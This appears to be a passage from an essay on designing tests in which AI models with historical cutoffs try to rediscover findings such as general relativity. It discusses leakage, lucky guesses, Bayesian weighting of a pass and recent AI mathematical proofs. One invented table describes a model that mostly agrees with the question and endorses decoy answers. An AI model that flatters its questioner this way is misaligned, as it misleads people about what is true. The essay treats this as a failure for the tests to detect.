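If a guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one success 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and 5,000 attempts will do so over 99% of the time. Testers must therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and report how many succeeded. Zhao and colleagues report both the success rate and whether a model succeeded at all, which can give very different impressions. For example, Prim's algorithm counts as recovered because one of the three models found it in 4 of its 128 attempts.

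A test can fairly allow a model many attempts, since a field of 1,000 scientists also makes many attempts. But the scientists have to work out which of them is right without already knowing the answer. If a grader who knows the answer picks the correct response out of 1,000, the grader has done that work for the model.

The model should therefore choose one answer to each question to submit before anyone grades them. Testers can then grade all the answers and compare the model's choices with random selection. Suppose that 4 of a model's 100 answers to each question are right. Choosing at random, it would submit a right one 4% of the time. If it does so 40% of the time, it can recognise a good idea, whereas a model that stays near 4% produces correct answers but can't pick them out.

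Models may be better at recognising a good idea than at producing one, which is a reason to score the two abilities separately. According to a summary of *Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI*, which tested models on 4,760 scientific events, the models could identify plausible research directions among competing candidates but could not reliably predict outcomes. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, comments from a copy of itself raised Qwen3-4B Thinking's average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%. The comments helped it succeed more often on algorithms it could already recover, but the share of algorithms it recovered stayed at 50%.

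### Plotting success against the discovery rate

The results can go on a single chart where each target is a point, with its estimated discovery rate on the horizontal axis and the model's success rate on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis should be logarithmic because the discovery rates differ by factors of a hundred or more. A horizontal bar through each point shows the uncertainty in the historical estimate. If testers allow one attempt per target, they should use the discovery rate per searcher where they can estimate it.

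The table gives invented results for four kinds of model, each allowed one submitted answer per target.

| What the model mostly relies on | Near targets | Middling targets | Distant targets | Decoys endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of later text | 45% | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Recombining what specialists knew | 60% | 20% | 2% | 25% |
| Greater originality | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Agreeing with the question | 50% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

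A model that has memorized the answers is unlikely to do much worse on distant targets. Its success should depend more on how famous a finding is today, which testers can estimate by counting mentions in modern text. It should also reject decoys easily, because later books explain what was wrong with them. A model that recombines existing knowledge should succeed mainly on findings that several people made independently. With a more original model, success would still fall with distance but stay well above zero for the distant targets. A partial leak could produce a similar pattern, so testers would also want to see success rise gradually across the cutoffs.

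Errors in the historical estimates add scatter to the chart and also flatten the line, because some targets that look distant are really near and vice versa. When an estimate rests on the gap between just two discoveries, the top of its 90% range is 60 times the bottom. If the true rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1% and 100% a year, errors of that size would cut the slope roughly in half. A model that only recombines existing knowledge could then look more original than it is.

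Testers can show part of this uncertainty by randomly drawing each target's rate from its range, refitting the line and repeating this a thousand times. But this doesn't undo the flattening and can make it worse. It is safer to compare only targets whose ranges don't overlap. In the set for 1930, radar is clearly nearer than xerography or Shannon's theorem, while linear programming could belong almost anywhere below radar. Finding 40 clear cases at each end would take far more historical research than anyone seems to have done for a rediscovery test.

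## What a success or a failure would show

Suppose a model with a 1911 cutoff writes down the field equations of general relativity. Anyone who concludes that it can make discoveries is relying on six claims:

1. The answer contains the finding. Vague sentences may only sound like it, but an answer that gives 1.7 seconds of arc for starlight passing the Sun has more than the right words.
2. The model did not already have the finding. No search of a large corpus can rule out every leak, but it can make a leak much less likely than a pass without one.
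3. The model did not get there by luck. Making it submit a single answer deals with most of this.
4. A well-read specialist of the time could not easily have done the same. The historical record gives a rough idea of whether this is true, and matching a good specialist is still an achievement.
5. The model understands what it found. A system can make correct predictions without any grasp of the law behind them. Testers can ask it to apply its theory to a problem that the test didn't mention.
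6. The same ability would work on open problems. In a test, somebody has picked a question that they know has a good answer. On the other hand, past results are also the main evidence we have about human scientists.

A pass is most convincing when the target is general relativity. A model can't reach it by practising on similar problems, because the physics of 1911 offers very few. Nobody can redefine the target afterwards to suit the model's answer. As far as anyone knows, only Einstein reached it unaided, which is why Hassabis would accept a pass as a sign of AGI. To check that the ability carries over, Benrimoh and colleagues would follow a pass with a second test, in which the system gets all of today's knowledge and an open problem.

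### How much a pass should count

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system can make discoveries like the target. There is also a 5% chance that the finding has leaked into the training data, in which case any system passes 90% of the time. Without a leak, a system that can make such discoveries passes half the time, and a system without that ability guesses the answer 1% of the time.

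chance of a pass if able = 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.52

chance of a pass if not able = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 0.055

chance that it is able, after a pass = (0.10 × 0.52) / (0.10 × 0.52 + 0.90 × 0.055) ≈ 0.51

So a pass raises the observer's estimate from 10% to about 50%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from leakage, which accounts for more than four in five passes by systems that lack the ability. Cutting the chance of a leak to 1% would raise the estimate to about 75%. Ruling out lucky guesses but leaving the chance of a leak at 5% would raise it only to 56%.

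The table repeats the calculation for an easier and a harder target.

| | Near target | Middling target | Distant target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate if able, no leak | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Pass rate if not able, no leak | 30% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Estimate after a pass, 5% chance of a leak | 21% | 51% | 25% |
| Estimate after a pass, 1% chance of a leak | 23% | 75% | 55% |
| Estimate after a pass, no leak | 23% | 85% | 92% |
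| Estimate after a failure, 5% chance of a leak | 3% | 5% | 9% |

A pass on the distant target is the best evidence in the table, but only if the training data is clean. With a 5% chance of a leak, it is barely better evidence than a pass on the near target, because even an able system would rarely reach the distant target without a leak. Cleaning the data matters much less for the near target, because most systems that pass it despite lacking the ability do so without a leak.

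Benrimoh and colleagues would be more impressed by five or ten passes than by one. Whether they should be depends on whether the leaks are independent. If each of five middling targets has a separate 5% chance of having leaked, five passes out of five raise the estimate above 99.9%. But one modern physics textbook in the corpus could reveal the answers to all five. If there is a single 5% chance that everything has leaked, five passes raise the estimate only to 18%, which is lower than after one pass. Testers should be suspicious of a perfect record, because a model that has read the answers passes nearly every time, whereas an able one would probably have failed on some of the targets. Three passes out of five would be far more convincing, raising the estimate to 90%.

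### Is it only recombination?

If a model worked out natural selection from the literature of 1857, a sceptic could object that the ingredients were all in print, and that a machine that had read everything only had to put the right ones together. On this view, rediscovering a finding that several people made independently shows only that a system can combine existing ideas.

But Wallace also combined existing ideas, and people don't think less of him for it. Combining ideas can also solve problems that specialists couldn't. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* gives the example of an OpenAI model that combined techniques from two fields to disprove a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about points in the plane.

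The sceptic is right that a system passing only on near targets would mostly bring forward what people would have found anyway, though it could still speed up research a great deal. If people have a 10% chance of making a finding each year, a machine that makes it today saves ten years on average, compared with a hundred years if the chance is 1%.

### Right predictions without the law

Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but he had no law of gravity. Newton found one, and it also explained the tides and falling bodies. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network takes the same step from predicting orbits to finding a law of gravity.

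They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions of the planets' next positions were almost perfect (R², a measure of fit in which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law is:

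F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The model's answers fitted a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple statistical method, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

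Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. This is weaker evidence, because the test covered only five solar systems, the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and these models are now far behind the best.

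Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the planetary model. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were next to each other, and it learned this badly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, added noise during training to make the model less sensitive to its own small errors, and varied how many past positions it was given.

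The researchers could read the size and shape of the orbit almost exactly from the internal activity of a model that had access to 100 positions, and the gravitational force (R² about 0.999) from that of a model that had access to only two. The first model resembles Kepler's approach and the second Newton's. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions, so a tester who graded only on predictive accuracy would have preferred the model without Newton's law.

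This is good evidence that the original failure came partly from the set-up, but it doesn't show that a network can find Newton's law by itself. Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions because they knew that Newton's law requires no more. This gave the model a hint, as BACON's builders did when they supplied sines for the law of refraction. Vafa and colleagues also point out that reading a quantity from a model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses it.

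A rediscovery test should include a follow-up question about something that the finding explains but the original question leaves out. For example, if a model has proposed general relativity, testers could give it its own theory in a fresh conversation and ask what happens to a spinning gyroscope in orbit.

### Is there a step that language models can't take?

Zahavy thinks a language model would fail to rediscover general relativity for a reason that more text would not fix. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction works out the consequences of assumptions, and abduction proposes a new assumption to explain something surprising. He thinks AI has mastered induction and is rapidly getting better at deduction. He accepts that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and that it might also identify the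 conflict that bothered Einstein, between Newton's gravity acting at a distance and the newer theory of electromagnetic fields.

Zahavy thinks a language model can't come up with the assumptions. Newton's theory fitted the data extremely well. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches its response to gravity, which is why all bodies fall alike. Astronomers blamed the drift in Mercury's orbit on an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce, and might have preferred an extra planet to a new geometry. Einstein started from the thought that a man falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Zahavy argues that this step depends on a physical sense of falling, and he suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

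This describes how Einstein did it, but it doesn't show that his was the only way. Textbooks stated in plain words that all bodies fall alike, and a system could ask why without imagining how falling feels. Physicists later derived the same equations from particle physics without imagining a falling man, although they already knew the result. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues conversely that if language-based systems keep succeeding at science, that would suggest scientific reasoning doesn't require an explicit model of the world.

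Researchers can test Zahavy's claim, but not with Hassabis's 1911 cutoff. Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, so the model's training data may include the assumption that Zahavy thinks it could never form, and a pass would not refute him. Testers would need a cutoff at the end of 1906 and two versions of the question, one that states the equivalence and one that doesn't. If a strong model succeeded only with the first version, the result would support Zahavy's claim.

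### Choosing what to work on

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, by Michael Shalyt and colleagues, divides discoveries in physics into three categories. Category A covers new solutions, predictions and devices; B covers new laws and formulas; and C covers new principles or mathematical languages. General relativity belongs in C, and in July 2026 Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI discovery in that category.

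They think AI can already be creative. Their examples include Anthropic's Fable model, which disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, with a construction that mathematicians could explain only afterwards. They think AI lacks the skill of judging which new ideas are worth the effort. The best physicists have this skill but rarely write down how they do it, so models have little to learn from. Developers also train models to give answers that most experts would find sensible, but a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first.

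Shalyt and colleagues suggest that if AI systems can rediscover old theories but still produce nothing comparable about the real world, the obstacle may lie partly in physics itself, because the remaining theories may be too complex or impossible to test. But the systems may also be unable to choose what to work on, which Shalyt and colleagues consider part of the missing skill. Rediscovery tests normally specify the problem, so a system without that skill could pass every historical test and never find anything new. To separate the two explanations, testers would have to give a system all the physics of a period and let it choose its own problem.

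### Would it count as a discovery?

Some philosophers would deny that the system had discovered anything, however well it did, because they think a discoverer needs competence in the field, insight into the limits of that competence, or general knowledge of the subject. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reply that people sometimes make discoveries without these. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed recurring "scruff" in the output of a new radio telescope. She could not explain it but kept recording it, and its source turned out to be the first known pulsar.

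Duede and Friedman propose that a discoverer is anyone or anything that reveals or bridges a gap in our knowledge. Their definition excludes the farmers who found pieces of China's Terracotta Army while digging a well. It does include a system in which a language model wrote rules for packing items into bins and a program scored each attempt. After about a million rounds, the system had produced a rule that beat the two standard ones. They accept that AI systems may lack the social standing of a discoverer, but see little reason to keep withholding it.

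These examples are less clear than presented. Bell Burnell had helped build the telescope and knew its output well enough to see that this signal was unusual, which is a kind of competence. In the packing case, the program that scored the attempts did much of the selecting, so it is debatable how much credit belongs to the language model.

A rediscovery doesn't fill a gap in our knowledge, because we already have the finding. It can only show that a system can fill such gaps when it doesn't have the answer. Someone deciding whether to use the system on open problems needs to know whether it can do this, regardless of what philosophers call this ability.

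### What a failure leaves open

In the worked example, a failure on the middling target lowers the estimate from 10% to about 5%, assuming nothing prevents an able system from using its ability. If bad scans and missing journals prevent seven out of ten able systems from using their ability, the pass rate for able systems drops from 50% to 15%, and a failure lowers the estimate only to about 9%.

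Some discoveries required new experiments. Before 1911, physicists disagreed about how a metal's electrical resistance would behave near absolute zero. Some expected it to fall gradually to zero, others to level off, and Lord Kelvin thought it might rise again. Nobody could have worked out from the literature that the resistance of mercury vanishes abruptly at about four degrees above absolute zero. If a model that can't order experiments fails to predict superconductivity, it has failed at something no physicist could have done without experiments either.

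The planetary experiments show how easily a failure can mislead. Vafa and colleagues' model failed to learn a law of gravity from 20 billion tokens of orbit data. Liu and colleagues then got a very different result from simulated orbits by changing how the model took in the data, so the earlier failure didn't show that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can't learn such a law.

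A model may also fail because it relies too heavily on the old theory. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes artificial universes in which the evidence either agrees or conflicts with familiar science. Prior knowledge can speed up a language model's search when it is correct, but lead the model back to the familiar answer when it is wrong. For the same reason, a model trained on nineteenth-century physics might retain the ether, as Poincaré did. This failure should count against the model, because giving up a successful theory is a large part of the task.

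### What the new proofs settle

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture states, roughly, that waves can focus very intensely, but only briefly. The proof relies on a newly constructed auxiliary equation and also settles two other central conjectures. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version for the proof checker Lean the next day.

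A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. Fast methods exist for computing the determinant. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

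As evidence of ability, these proofs avoid most of the weaknesses of a rediscovery test. Nobody had the answers, so they could not have leaked. Lean checked every step, which leaves much less room for generous grading. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one in the paper, as 新智元 points out in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The results also show that AI can do more than repeat what people have already found. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the VP ≠ VNP result goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

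A list of successes is easier to interpret with a count of the attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives this count for the results that OpenAI released on 6 October with its statement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model tried about 4,000 open problems and got results on 372 of them, or 9%. It completely solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten problems, so outsiders can't tell how much the other prompts helped the model.

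The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP are themselves a multiple. miho (2026), in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, describes them as independent, and according to 张 they share some ideas but differ at key steps. 新智元 puts the gap between them at 3 hours and 47 minutes. People had tried for 47 years without success, which suggests a human discovery rate below about 6% a year. Machines may therefore soon find results that people would not, and the historical record measures only how likely people were to find them. The short gap exaggerates the coincidence, because it is the time between the publications rather than the discoveries, and because both companies' models presumably learned from many of the same papers.

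None of this shows that AI can do what Einstein did. Sogge and Valiant had already stated what needed to be proved, and Hassabis said in 2025 that solving a conjecture would not be enough. A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows from its axioms, but as Shalyt and colleagues point out, Lean isn't designed to detect that the axioms need replacing. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so the mathematical proofs don't refute him either. OpenAI's October announcement did include a physics result, a proof that the theory of the strong nuclear force is mathematically sound, which experts were still reviewing. Such a proof would strengthen the mathematical basis of an accepted theory without replacing the theory.

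Controlled tests can still add evidence about how well AI systems form theories from observations. Testers can supply a principle in one run and withhold it in the next, or build a world in which a familiar law is false. No such comparison would be possible if a present-day system proposed a new theory of gravity. Mathematical targets such as Turing's machine remain useful for measuring vintage models, but we can no longer learn much from them about what AI in general can do. Most targets in a new test should come from physics, chemistry and biology, where a system has to work out which accepted belief the evidence contradicts.
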